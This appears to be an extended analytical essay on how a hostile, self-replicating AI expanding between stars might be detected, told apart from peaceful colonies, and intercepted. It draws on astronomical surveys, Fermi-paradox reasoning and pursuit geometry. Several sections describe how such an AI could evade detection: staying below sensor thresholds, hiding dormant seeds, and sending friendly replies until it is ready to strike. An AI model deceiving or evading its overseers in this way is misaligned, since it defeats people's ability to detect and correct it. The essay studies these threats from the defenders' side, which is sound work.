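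Several other proposals apply only to craft close to the speed of light. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, suggest looking for starlight that such craft reflect. A mirror coming towards us at 0.1c raises the frequency of light from our direction by 22%, but one at 0.9c multiplies the frequency by 19, turning yellow light into extreme ultraviolet. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, apply a similar idea to the faint microwaves left over from the Big Bang, and think present technology could detect the scattered radiation. But they put the safe speed within a galaxy's gas at about two-thirds of light speed, where the effect is small. A swarm in the Milky Way would probably fly too slowly to produce either sign clearly.

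Gravitational waves are even less useful. Vidal and colleagues report calculations suggesting that future detectors might pick up a craft with the mass of the Moon changing speed by 0.3c at a distance of 3 to 33 light-years. But the heaviest probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's main plan has a launch mass of only 35 tonnes. The craft's path is a more practical clue, because an object moving very fast along a line from one star to another is unlikely to be natural. This clue only helps once someone has detected the object.

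### A small ship slowing down

To stop at a star, a craft has to lose all its kinetic energy. A rocket does this by firing towards its destination, so its exhaust points at the defenders. Wiblin, retelling an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares the exhaust of a braking invasion fleet to a giant beacon that shines for thousands of years. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) notes that high speed could make the plume look even brighter, because motion towards the observer concentrates its light forwards. A source that shines equally in all directions would look about 50% brighter at 0.1c and more than 300 times brighter at 0.9c.

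The best-known estimates of how far away a starship would be visible come from a 1995 study by the engineer Robert Zubrin. Centauri Dreams summarises them in *To Detect a Starship* (2012) and its sequel, *SETI* (2012). Zubrin's standard ship has a mass of a million tonnes. Some versions brake with a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose field pushes against the gas ahead and makes it radiate.

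| Sign | Source | Zubrin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays | Antimatter engine emitting 10,000 terawatts | 7.5 photons a year per square metre at 1 ly, too few to detect |
| X-rays | Fusion engine | Just possible at 1 ly, lost in the background at 10 ly |
| Visible light | Antimatter rocket with a jet of 120,000 terawatts | 20 ly with the 5-metre Palomar telescope, about 300 ly with Hubble |
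| Radio waves | Million-tonne fusion ship braking with a magnetic sail | 400 ly with a 6 km antenna in orbit |
| Radio waves | 10,000-tonne ship braking in the same way | 40 ly with a 6 km antenna, 200 ly with a 30 km one |

Zubrin chose such a large ship because he expected living crews on long voyages, and called the mass a speculative guess. A hostile AI has no crew. Suppose instead that a 1,000-tonne ship brakes from 0.1c to rest over ten years. Its kinetic energy is

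$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^6\ \text{kg} \times (3 \times 10^7\ \text{m/s})^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{20}\ \text{J},$$

and spreading this over ten years gives an average of 1.4 × 10¹² W, about a fourteenth of the power that humanity uses. From 10 ly away, even if all of it came out as visible light, the ship would have a brightness of about magnitude 38. (Astronomers' magnitudes run backwards, and five more means a hundred times fainter.) A square metre of mirror would collect one photon every eight hours.

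Hoang and Loeb's figure for JWST's detection limit in an exposure of about three hours works out at roughly magnitude 29, so the ship is some 5,000 times too faint. JWST could see it only from within about 0.14 ly. If the ship sheds its energy at a steady rate on its way to the Solar System, it comes within that range about three and a half years before it stops, and JWST would detect it then only if someone pointed the telescope at it. The Vera Rubin Observatory's survey covers large areas of sky, so nobody would need to know where to look, but its normal exposures reach only magnitude 25, and it would pick the ship up about a year before arrival.

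A real engine could be brighter or dimmer than this. A rocket puts extra energy into its exhaust, so it might release twice as much energy in total, but much of that need not be visible light. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) describes the exhaust of one kind of fusion engine as glowing mainly in the first 1 to 10 km behind the ship, but leaves how far away it could be detected to future work.

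Zubrin's radio estimate looks much better for the defenders. In his scaling, the detection range is proportional to the square root of the ship's mass, so his 6 km antenna should detect the 1,000-tonne ship from about 13 ly. But the signal has a frequency of around 12 kHz, and a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that the solar wind near the Earth blocks anything below about 24 kHz, so the antenna would have to be in the outer Solar System. Interstellar gas is probably a worse obstacle. The standard formula for absorption in ionised gas suggests that the thin cloud around the Sun would absorb a 12 kHz signal within a small fraction of a light year. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) also finds that earlier estimates of how well these sails work were somewhat optimistic compared with its own simulations.

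The gas that a magnetic sail hits may also glow at higher frequencies, from visible light to X-rays. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) compares this glow with that of the shock fronts ahead of runaway neutron stars, but predicts that a ship's would be much fainter.

Millidge's beacon therefore describes a large fleet reasonably well but a single ship poorly. About 5,000 of these ships would have to brake in the same small patch of sky to reach JWST's detection limit from 10 light-years. A patient AI could also send a lighter craft. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) cites a calculation by Perakis and Hein that an electric sail, which uses charged wires instead of a magnetic field, could stop a 10-tonne craft from 0.05c over some decades. If that takes 35 years, the craft releases about a billion watts, which is about the output of a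 large power station.

### Growth against concealment

A probe that has arrived unseen still has to build something, which makes it harder to hide. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ W and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, so an industry that starts at our present level needs about 44 doublings to use the full output of a Sun-like star. A sensor that can detect a 1% drop in the star's light would miss the first 37 doublings, leaving fewer than seven before the industry uses all of it. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity adds only 3.3 doublings of warning.

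| Share of starlight the sensor can notice | Doublings left | Time left, doubling monthly | Time left, doubling yearly | Time left, doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 7 months | 7 years | 66 years |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 13 months | 13 years | 133 years |
| One millionth | 19.9 | 20 months | 20 years | 199 years |
| One billionth | 29.9 | 2.5 years | 30 years | 299 years |

These times apply to a sensor in the same system. An observer 10 light-years away who can notice 1% coverage sees it ten years late, and if the machinery doubles every year, the star is fully enclosed by then. Some people take even monthly doubling seriously. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a million-tonne colony doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, but admits that this ignores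 the problem of getting rid of heat. Heat may well set the real limit on growth, and infrared telescopes can detect it.

The AI could stop growing just below the level at which its neighbours would notice. How much this would delay its spread depends on the mass of its replicating machinery. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a complete Dyson swarm needs about 18 minutes to launch a probe with a 30-gram replicator at 0.5c towards every star in the Milky Way. A swarm that used only 1% of the starlight would need 30 hours, and one that used a millionth would need 34 years, so an AI with such light replicators could hide with little delay. With 500-tonne machinery, the launches would take 60,000 years at 1% of the starlight, though slowing the probes to 0.1c would cut that to about 33 years. Sensors would therefore clearly need to detect swarms that use less than 1% of a star's light. If they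 could detect the use of a millionth, an AI with heavy machinery would have to choose between growing and hiding, because even launches at 0.1c would then take over 300,000 years.

Hiding does have a military cost, since a swarm that has kept itself small has little power available when somebody finds it.

A dormant seed does no work, so it gives off only the heat it absorbs from the star, as any rock does. A dark object 20 metres across, at Pluto's distance from the Sun, would shine at about magnitude 43 in reflected sunlight. That is a hundred times fainter than the braking ship, even though the ship is 10 ly away and the seed is in our own Solar System. The seed would also be one of an enormous number of natural bodies of the same size. Another reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that astronomers know of a 300-metre asteroid sharing the Earth's orbit only because its path takes it unusually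 far from the Sun. The seed could wait for thousands of years and start building when nobody was looking.

### What a sensor network would add

A civilisation that expected trouble would spread its detectors well beyond one star. Millidge's plan, in Wiblin's summary, uses interferometers spanning light years and sentinel probes far outside the Galaxy to look for any object whose size, speed or spectrum doesn't fit natural debris. Millidge designed it against an attack from another galaxy, but parts of it would also suit an AI spreading within our own.

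An interferometer combines the light from separate telescopes to match the sharpness of a single telescope as wide as the gap between them. To make out a structure 1 km across from 1,000 light-years away, in infrared light with a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the telescopes would have to be about 95 million km apart, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But moving the telescopes farther apart does not collect more light, so for a faint ship the total area of the mirrors matters more.

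The defenders would need a mirror some 400 metres across, with about 5,000 times JWST's collecting area, to see the 1,000-tonne ship from 10 ly in a three-hour exposure. With the same field of view as JWST's main camera, this telescope would take almost 5,000 years to cover the whole sky once. The ship brakes for only ten years, so each station would need about 500 such telescopes to get one look at it. Nearly 2 billion stations, each watching out to 10 ly, would cover the Galaxy's disc if it is 1,000 ly thick. That comes to roughly a trillion telescopes, or about ten per star system. A civilisation that had settled most of the Galaxy could probably build that many, whereas one with a few dozen colonies could only watch its own neighbourhood.

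This network would miss some craft. A ship that braked over a century instead of a decade would be ten times fainter. A coasting craft would still be nearly invisible, and radar would not help much, because the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Millidge suggests spreading clouds of dust along likely routes, so that incoming craft slow down and light up. Hoang and Loeb's formula implies that a cloud a thousand times denser than ordinary interstellar gas would raise the heating of a 20-metre craft from 10 kilowatts to 10 megawatts. That is still far too faint to see from the next star, so the clouds would work only with sensors close by.

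Wiblin thinks that galaxy-wide monitoring would make it quite possible to find self-replicating probes that had slipped through and begun to build. This is plausible, since a well-placed sensor within a system could detect a new factory many doublings before anyone outside noticed it. But the network would not detect a dormant seed until it became active, unless someone had searched the system rock by rock.

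### Hostile or harmless?

Suppose the network detects that a star 200 light-years away has lost 1% of its light. The cause could be a hostile swarm or a colony building a power station. Both would take planets apart and give off the same heat, so the infrared spectrum wouldn't show the builder's intent. Finding lasers wouldn't settle the question either, because an array that pushes cargo between planets can also launch probes or burn a neighbour, and Wiblin recommends putting lasers on Dyson swarms for defence.

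A swarm's behaviour would be better evidence of hostility than its hardware. An industry that grew as fast as physics allows, launched probes at every star within reach and answered no messages would be alarming. But a peaceful colony in a hurry might also expand that way, and a failed transmitter would explain its silence. A hostile AI that understood what its neighbours were looking for could grow at a normal rate and send friendly replies until it was ready.

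Even a very reliable test runs into trouble because there are so many stars. If the Galaxy has 10¹¹ systems and the test wrongly reports a swarm at one harmless system in a million each year, the defenders receive

$$10^{11} \times 10^{-6} = 100{,}000$$

false alarms a year, or one every five minutes. Suppose that real breakouts happen once a century and the network never misses one. Only one alarm in 10 million would then be genuine. To have just one false alarm per century across the whole Galaxy, the rate for each system would have to be one in 10 trillion per year. Nobody knows the true rate for any of these sensors, since it depends on how often nature and peaceful industry imitate a swarm.

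Further checks would reduce the number of false alarms quickly, provided they are independent of the first. If a second test clears all but one in a thousand of the harmless systems, 100 false alarms a year remain, and a third test as good as the second leaves one every ten years. But two infrared telescopes looking at the same dusty star would give the same false alarm, so the second test would have to be of a different kind, such as a visit. A more sensitive sensor could detect a swarm earlier, but it would also raise more false alarms, because more natural objects look like a small swarm than like a large one.

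The 100,000 false alarms a year would be spread across the nearly 30,000 regional commands needed against a slow swarm, so each would get three or four. A command could investigate that many but not safely attack that many. However, if it questions a colony 10 light-years away, it must wait 20 years for an answer, and by then machinery that doubles every year will have grown a millionfold.

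## What have searches of the sky found so far?

Astronomers have looked for machine civilisations in other galaxies, around several million nearby stars and, much less thoroughly, in the Solar System, but have found none. Most of these searches could detect only a large swarm, so they do not rule out a hostile AI with a smaller one.

### Other galaxies

A swarm that had filled a galaxy would turn part of the galaxy's starlight into infrared. In 1999 James Annis looked for galaxies that were too dim for their size and motions, and found none that had lost three-quarters or more of their light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), by the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues, proposed looking for this infrared instead, with the WISE satellite. Wright's team planned to cover about 100,000 galaxies and hoped to rule out any civilisation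 using more than a quarter of its galaxy's starlight.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), led by Roger Griffith, could rule out only galaxies in which machines reprocess more than 85% of the starlight. Griffith's team expected the limit to fall to 50% once somebody had checked the 50 most extreme cases. The search was difficult because dust warmed by young stars, or by a black hole at the centre, can give a galaxy the same infrared colours as such machines would.

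Two surveys from 2026 claim to do much better. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) examined 19,617 galaxies, half of them within about 275 million light-years. They set an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat by treating all of its light at the longer WISE wavelengths as possible waste heat. The typical limit is just under 2% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They conclude that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 could be producing room-temperature waste heat equal to 21% of a Milky Way-like galaxy's starlight.

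This conclusion is too strong. Huang and colleagues count only galaxies whose ceiling is below 21%, and a galaxy that contained such a swarm would have a higher ceiling and not be counted. About 5% of their sample, nearly 1,000 galaxies, are bright enough in the infrared to hide a swarm of this size. Most are probably just dusty, but the method cannot show that. The survey also leaves out galaxies with the colours of an active black hole or a burst of star formation, which are the colours a galaxy full of machines would have.

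Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, make the same complaint about the excluded galaxies. Their sample has only 129 galaxies, but they model each one in detail, using its brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm has to dim the starlight by as much as it adds in heat, but a hot cloud around a black hole doesn't have to, so the full spectrum can often be used to tell them apart. To test the method, they added artificial swarms of various sizes to the real data. They could detect a swarm that used at least 4–5% of the light of an old, quiet galaxy, or about 20% of the light of a spiral that is still forming stars, like the Milky Way.

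Curtis and colleagues could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without a swarm. Because the sample is so small, they can say only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms using a quarter of the starlight. Their model can also produce false positives. In M77, a galaxy with a very dusty black hole, it attributed 18% of the starlight to a swarm. The figure fell to 10% when they excluded the galaxy's centre, so the black hole was probably producing much of the false signal.

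Radio searches give tighter limits, but only on civilisations that broadcast. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies could be transmitting at the level of a type III civilisation, though the limit weakens to one in two thousand at 250 GHz. A hostile AI has little reason to transmit in all directions at such power.

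Even at the best of these thresholds, a very large swarm could go undetected. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 4% of the light equals the output of 4 billion average stars. Most of a galaxy's light comes from a minority of bright stars. An AI that enclosed only red dwarfs, which are faint but last far longer, could therefore hold most of the stars while using only a small share of the light. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 ly away, applying their method to our neighbourhood. A complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would be about ten times too faint for that astronomer to detect. Humanity would become visible only after enclosing the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 ly.

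### Seven odd stars

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can search star by star. Carrigan's study of infrared sources from the IRAS satellite found a few ambiguous objects but no convincing Dyson swarm. The most suspicious result came in 2024, when *Project Hephaistos* picked out seven stars from a sample of about 5 million within 1,000 ly. All seven were red dwarfs that seemed to give off far too much infrared, as if swarms were capturing 7% to 17% of their light.

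Young stars often have warm dust around them, but the spectra the project later obtained looked like those of ordinary, mature red dwarfs. The remaining explanations were an unusual kind of dust disc, an actual swarm, or something behind the star. WISE cannot separate objects only a few arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a faint star and a distant, dusty galaxy behind it would look like one source. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) soon reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do.

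| Candidate | Distance | Starlight apparently captured | What follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 ly | 8% | Radio source nearby, probably a background galaxy |
| B | 690 ly | 7% | Strong evidence of a background source, also seen in radio |
| C | 720 ly | 14% | Strong evidence of a background source, seen in the near infrared |
| D | 690 ly | 16% | Background galaxy, confirmed by JWST |
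| E | 900 ly | 8% | Background galaxy, confirmed by JWST |
| F | 860 ly | 17% | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| G | 820 ly | 13% | Active black hole in a background galaxy, confirmed by radio imaging |

The evidence on A, B, C and F comes from Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They checked whether the infrared came from the star's exact position and looked for neighbours in deeper images. Candidate D passed both checks, but JWST then showed a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, so a clean result from older data is weak evidence that a star has no background source. Ren and colleagues also examined three similar stars that had narrowly missed the original list. One of them still shows no sign of a background source, but the result for candidate D means that this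 gives little reason to expect anything unusual there.

The 2024 team had expected background galaxies to affect very few stars. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding to their light, as *Project Hephaistos* acknowledged in 2026. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. That is too high, because many of the galaxies would have been visible in ordinary light and the team would have rejected those stars.

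If all seven candidates are false, the search raised 1.4 false alarms per million stars. At that rate, a search of a galaxy of 10¹¹ systems would raise about 140,000. JWST spent nearly two hours of exposure time on each of the two stars it checked. Checking all 140,000 at that pace would take about 30 years of continuous observing, and would show only that the stars were harmless when the light left them.

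### Probes in the Solar System

In 2012 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu argued that searches of the Solar System had been far too incomplete to rule out alien probes, particularly ones only 1 to 10 metres across. A simple probability calculation supports their argument. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the Solar System contains a probe, and who searches 1% of the hiding places without finding it, should still put the chance at 49.7%.

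Coverage has improved since then, but unevenly. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph details about half a metre across on the Moon. The sharpest camera orbiting Mars has covered only a few per cent of the planet, and most small asteroids have been seen only as points of light. Even where good pictures exist, a person or a program still has to search them for objects that don't belong.

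The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, will make larger objects much easier to find. In about ten hours of early observations it found more than 2,000 previously unknown asteroids, and astronomers expect its ten-year survey to find millions. It should also find more objects from other stars. Astronomers had identified three by the end of 2025, all apparently natural.

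Rubin adds very little to the search for small probes. In a normal exposure, it could detect a dark object 1 km across almost as far away as Jupiter's orbit, but one 20 metres across only within about 40 million km of the Earth, roughly a quarter of the distance to the Sun. A sphere of that radius has less than a millionth of the volume inside Pluto's orbit.

An industry in the asteroid belt that used as much power as humanity does would give off about 14 times as much heat as a dark asteroid 100 km wide. Infrared surveys have measured the heat of more than 100,000 asteroids, many of them far less than 100 km wide, so they would probably have revealed such an industry long ago. The inner Solar System therefore almost certainly contains no large, active swarm, though there could still be dormant seeds in the Solar System.

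### How many probes should be here?

Wiley estimated how many probes should have reached us by now. If each mission aims to send one probe to every star, the number that reach the Solar System is

$$N_r = N_s \times f_r \times n_r \times G_r.$$

Here *Nₛ* is the number of societies that have ever existed in the Galaxy, counting each colony separately, *fᵣ* is the fraction that send self-replicating probes, *nᵣ* is the number of missions each of those societies launches, and *Gᵣ* is the fraction of the Galaxy that a mission reaches.

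| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Societies | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Fraction that send probes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Missions per society | 1 | 10 |
| Fraction of the Galaxy reached | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probes that reach the Solar System | 100 | 100 billion |

Wiley calls this result absurd and takes it as a measure of how hard the silence is to explain. The result depends almost entirely on the number of societies, which he took from a range of published guesses and then raised to allow for colonies. If humanity is the only technological species the Galaxy has produced, the estimate falls to zero and the silence needs no explanation. The estimate also counts every probe that ever arrived as still here, although some would have broken down or moved on.

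If the estimate is right, it severely limits the share of probes that could be hostile. With 100 arrivals, no more than about 3% of probes could be of a kind that consumes whatever it finds, or one would very probably have consumed the Solar System. With 100 billion arrivals, the limit would be about three in 100 billion. That many independent builders seem unlikely to have all been so careful, which makes the high estimates hard to reconcile with the Earth's survival.

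Perhaps the probes missed us. Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which each new colony has a one-in-three chance of founding others, so expansion dies out in places and leaves permanent gaps. Wiley found that the gaps fill in if colonies sometimes die or change their minds about expanding. The model fits a hostile AI even less well, because its machines would all have the same aim and few would stop expanding. A gap is still possible if the swarm is young or badly organised, but it doesn't easily explain billions of years without a visit.

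### Why hostile AI does not explain the silence

Astronomers have found no Dyson swarms, whether built by a civilisation or by an AI that destroyed its makers. People sometimes suggest that we see no aliens because each civilisation builds an AI that destroys it, but the AI would still exist afterwards and could expand and build swarms of its own. The suggestion therefore explains why we see no sign of either only if the AI then stops, hides, or spreads so fast that hardly anyone sees it before it arrives.

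An AI that stops spreading is no threat to its neighbours. One that hides and kills could explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, but Stross's version, in which the machines look for oxygen, is very unlikely. The Earth has had oxygen in its atmosphere for more than 2 billion years, long enough for such machines to cross the Galaxy hundreds of times, even at a hundredth of the speed of light.

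Machines that react only to radio are harder to rule out. Strong human transmissions have travelled only about 100 light-years. If the nearest listening post were 80 light-years away and sent a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as it detected our signals, the weapon would take another 800 years to arrive. We could be in this situation without knowing it, although there is no evidence that we are.

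### Observers live where no swarm has been

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence that hostile swarms are rare than it appears, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Suppose swarms arise in 90% of galaxies and destroy all life there. Every surviving civilisation would live in the other 10% and would see no swarm in its own galaxy. Survivors would see the same if swarms arose in only 1% of galaxies. We therefore cannot tell which is true from the absence of a swarm in the Milky Way, at least on the usual way of reasoning from what a typical observer would see. Some philosophers argue that we should also favour universes with more observers, which would make it more likely that swarms are rare.

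Other galaxies are better evidence, provided that swarms stay in the galaxy where they began. Astronomers could then expect to see 90% of galaxies transformed in one universe and 1% in the other. The surveys clearly rule out the first universe for any swarm that uses most of its galaxy's starlight. Astronomers would probably not see a takeover in progress, because nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled. Curtis and colleagues estimate that settling a galaxy takes between 1 million and 100 million years, which is at most about 1% of a typical galaxy's age.

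If swarms also cross between galaxies, the selection effect applies again, because the fastest ones become visible only shortly before they arrive. In Olson's geometry, seeing no expansion is compatible with about 34 times as many starting points for swarms travelling at 0.99c as for swarms travelling at 0.1c. The lack of sightings therefore rules out fewer fast swarms than slow ones, but it is not evidence that any fast swarms exist.

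In their 2021 paper on loud aliens, Hanson and colleagues argue that expanding civilisations already exist. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations ought to appear in the distant future, and humanity seems strangely early. Their explanation is that expanding civilisations are filling the Universe, and species like ours can appear only before it is full. Fitting this model to the timing of life on Earth and the lack of visible expansions, they estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the Universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

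A hostile AI would enforce this deadline as well as a friendly empire would. But the estimate depends on humanity having appeared surprisingly early, which may not be true. The longest-lived stars are red dwarfs, and if their planets are poor places for advanced life, humanity is not especially early and no deadline is needed to explain its timing. The fit also depends on expansions being easy to see.

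### Which swarms remain possible

| Kind of swarm | Where | Do the data exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large industry at work | Inner Solar System | Almost certainly |
| Dormant seeds a few metres across | Solar System | No |
| Complete Dyson swarm around a Sun-like star | Within about 1,000 ly | Probably |
| Swarm using about a tenth of a star's light | 5 million stars within 1,000 ly | Largely, but the search could have discarded a real one as dust |
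| Swarm using well under 1% of a star's light | Any other star | No |
| Galaxy-wide swarm using over 85% of the starlight | About 100,000 galaxies | Yes |
| Galaxy-wide swarm using 25% of the starlight | Other galaxies | Only as a common occurrence: up to 2.6% of galaxies could have one |
| Galaxy-wide swarm using under 4% of the starlight | Other galaxies | No |

Project Hephaistos searched 5 million stars, about one in 50,000 of those in the Milky Way. An earlier search by the project reached out to about 16,000 ly, but it set only weak limits except on swarms that covered nearly the whole star. A young swarm on the far side of the Galaxy could therefore have escaped notice even if its light has already reached us.

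All of these limits also describe the past, because light takes time to reach us. We see the typical galaxy in Huang's sample as it was about 270 million years ago, and a star 50,000 ly away as it was 50,000 years ago. If a hostile AI broke out near that star 40,000 years ago, no telescope could find any trace of it today, because its first light would not reach Earth for another 10,000 years. Any probes it launched towards us at the time at 0.1c would arrive in 460,000 years.

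## Could pursuers catch the swarm or surround it?

If the defenders detect a breakout early and are sure it is hostile, they can chase the swarm or meet it with forces already in its path. A chase could catch only the slower swarms. Interception works much better, but the forces have to be close to the breakout and on every side of it.

### Chasing the front

Let the front advance at speed *u*, and let pursuers leave the same star *T* years later at speed *w*. The front then has a lead of *uT*, which shrinks by *w* − *u* each year, so the pursuers need *uT*/(*w* − *u*) years to close the gap. Their distance from the star when they catch the front is

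$$R = \frac{uwT}{w - u}.$$

If the front moves at 0.5c and the pursuers leave 1,000 years late at 0.6c, they catch it 3,000 ly out. The Galaxy's disc is about 1,000 ly thick, so by then the swarm has already reached the top and bottom of the disc. If stars are as dense there as they are near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light-year, the swarm holds roughly 100 million stars. If the speeds are 0.99c and 0.999c, with the same delay, the pursuers catch the front about 110,000 ly out, which is more than the width of the Galaxy.

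| Front speed | Pursuers' speed | Where they catch it if they leave 1,000 years late | Longest delay that allows a catch within 100 ly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017c | 0.1c | 20 ly | 5,000 years |
| 0.33c | 0.5c | 1,000 ly | 100 years |
| 0.5c | 0.6c | 3,000 ly | 33 years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 9,900 ly | 10 years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 110,000 ly | 11 months |

The top two rows describe swarms that hop from star to star and stop to copy themselves. Pursuers don't need faster ships to catch these swarms, because they gain on them at every stop. A swarm that launches probes directly at distant stars never stops, so the pursuers would need faster ships. That advantage may be hard to get. If dust sets the top speed inside the disc, both sides face the same limit and the pursuers never catch up.

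The pursuers would also start late, because the swarm holds the star it spreads from and they have to come from other stars. Neighbours 10 light years away have to wait ten years for the first light showing the swarm's spread. Even if they leave at once, they need almost 17 more years at 0.6c to reach that star, and only then can they follow the part of the front moving away on the far side. By then they are nearly 27 years behind. If the front moves at 0.5c, they catch up 80 light years from the star, after flying through the swarm's territory, which by then includes some 8,600 stars.

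A non-stop chase also needs a large fleet. Ships that never stop cannot build copies of themselves, so the defenders have to launch one for every star they mean to attack. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that a Dyson swarm could power that many launches if each ship were very light, but a warship would probably weigh far more than a 30-gram replicator.

### Pursuers that copy themselves

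The defenders could launch fewer pursuers if the pursuers copied themselves, but these would probably fail to catch the swarm. Wiley explains why in his reply to a 2005 paper by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, which suggested that some exploring probes would mutate into predators, attack the others and slow the exploration of the Galaxy. Wiley objects that predators on Earth succeed because their prey rests, eats and wanders about. Probes fly outwards at top speed, and it would be very hard to chase one down between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. A predator would have to attack while its prey was copying itself at a star, but the predator must also stop to copy itself, so it would get no closer to the leading probes. Predators that copied themselves less often could overtake the probes ahead of them, but probes heading in other directions would still be moving away. Nicholson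 and Forgan likewise expect predators to have a hard time catching prey with the same top speed.

Wiley compares the probes and their predators to two populations of bacteria spreading across a dish. The predators start later and from inside the probes' territory, so in an endless dish they would never overtake the whole front. A galaxy has an edge, however, so the front eventually runs out of new stars. If the predators win every fight, which Wiley sees no reason to assume, they eventually destroy all the probes, but not before the swarm has reached the edge. Predators that arise east of the swarm's starting point cannot stop the front moving west, but they can protect the stars behind them to the east, a region Wiley calls a predator shadow.

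Predators can confine the probes if enough of them arise independently on all sides of the starting point. Wiley thinks this is unlikely, because each group would need its own copying error and good engineering should make such errors very rare. That objection doesn't apply to defenders who put their machines in place on purpose. Wiley's argument is therefore a strong one against chasing the swarm, but it leaves open whether forces already in place when the AI breaks out could surround it. The argument is also little help in estimating how many machines survive once the two sides meet, which requires population models such as the one in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019).

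### Interception from ahead

A garrison is a force that stays permanently in one star system. Suppose that one is at a distance *L* from the breakout, sees it as soon as the light arrives and at once sends interceptors straight towards it at speed *w*. The front has already covered *uL*/*c*, and the two sides then approach each other at *u* + *w*. They meet at a distance from the swarm's origin of

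$$R = \frac{uL(1 + w/c)}{u + w}.$$

If the swarm and the garrison both travel at 0.5c and the garrison starts 100 light-years from the origin, they meet 75 light-years from the origin, 150 years after the breakout, when the swarm holds about 7,000 stars. If the garrison starts 10 light-years away, they meet at 7.5 light-years after 15 years, when the swarm holds about seven stars.

| Front speed | Interceptors' speed | Stars held when met, garrison 100 ly away | Stars held when met, garrison 10 ly away | Concealment that leaves a garrison 10 ly away without warning |
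|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017c | 0.1c | 65 | Only the first | 590 years |
| 0.1c | 0.1c | 2,800 | 3 | 90 years |
| 0.5c | 0.5c | 7,000 | 7 | 10 years |
| 0.9c | 0.9c | 14,000 | 14 | 13 months |

The interceptors' speed matters much less than in a chase. If the garrison 100 ly away waited at home, the 0.5c swarm would hold about 17,000 stars when it arrived. Interceptors sent out at 0.5c would reduce this to 7,000, and even at the speed of light they would reduce it only to 5,000. Halving the distance to the garrison cuts the number of stars to an eighth. Defenders with a limited budget should therefore buy more garrisons before faster ships. Even ships slower than the swarm are useful if they start in front of it.

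Close spacing requires many more garrisons, however. A sphere with a radius of 10 ly contains about 17 stars in the Sun's neighbourhood, so the defenders must garrison at least one system in 17 to have a garrison within 10 ly of every star. If they accept 100 ly, one system in 17,000 is enough. Reducing the distance tenfold takes a thousand times as many garrisons, but the swarm they meet is then a thousandth of the size.

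These figures assume the garrison notices the breakout at once. If the AI stays hidden for the first 50 years, a garrison 100 ly away meets the 0.5c swarm at 87.5 ly instead of 75, and the swarm by then holds about 11,000 stars. If the AI stays hidden for longer than the warning time from that distance, *L*(1/*u* − 1/*c*), the garrison gets no warning. At 0.5c the warning time is 100 years for a garrison 100 ly away but only ten years for one 10 ly away. If the closer garrison gets no warning, it has to fight unprepared, though it still meets a much smaller swarm.

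An AI with very light replicators could plausibly stay hidden for decades, as suggested by the earlier figure of 34 years for a launch using a millionth of its star's light. If the defenders' sensors missed such a launch at 0.5c, the probes would surprise every garrison within 34 light-years. Garrisons therefore need sensors near every possible breakout, and extra ships cannot make up for missing sensors.

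The formula also assumes that ships can meet the front anywhere. If Wiley is right that fighting between the stars is impractical, the interceptors have to choose a star and get there before the swarm does. The meeting point would then be up to one swarm hop further out than the formula gives.

### Closing the gaps

A single garrison meets only the nearest part of the front, and the rest carries on in other directions. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011) gives a general version of a simple mathematical rule for catching one fugitive in open ground when everybody has the same top speed. The pursuers can win only if the fugitive starts inside the region enclosed by a string stretched around their outermost positions. A fugitive who starts outside that region can escape by running straight away from all of them. Surrounding the fugitive takes at least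 three pursuers on flat ground and at least four in space.

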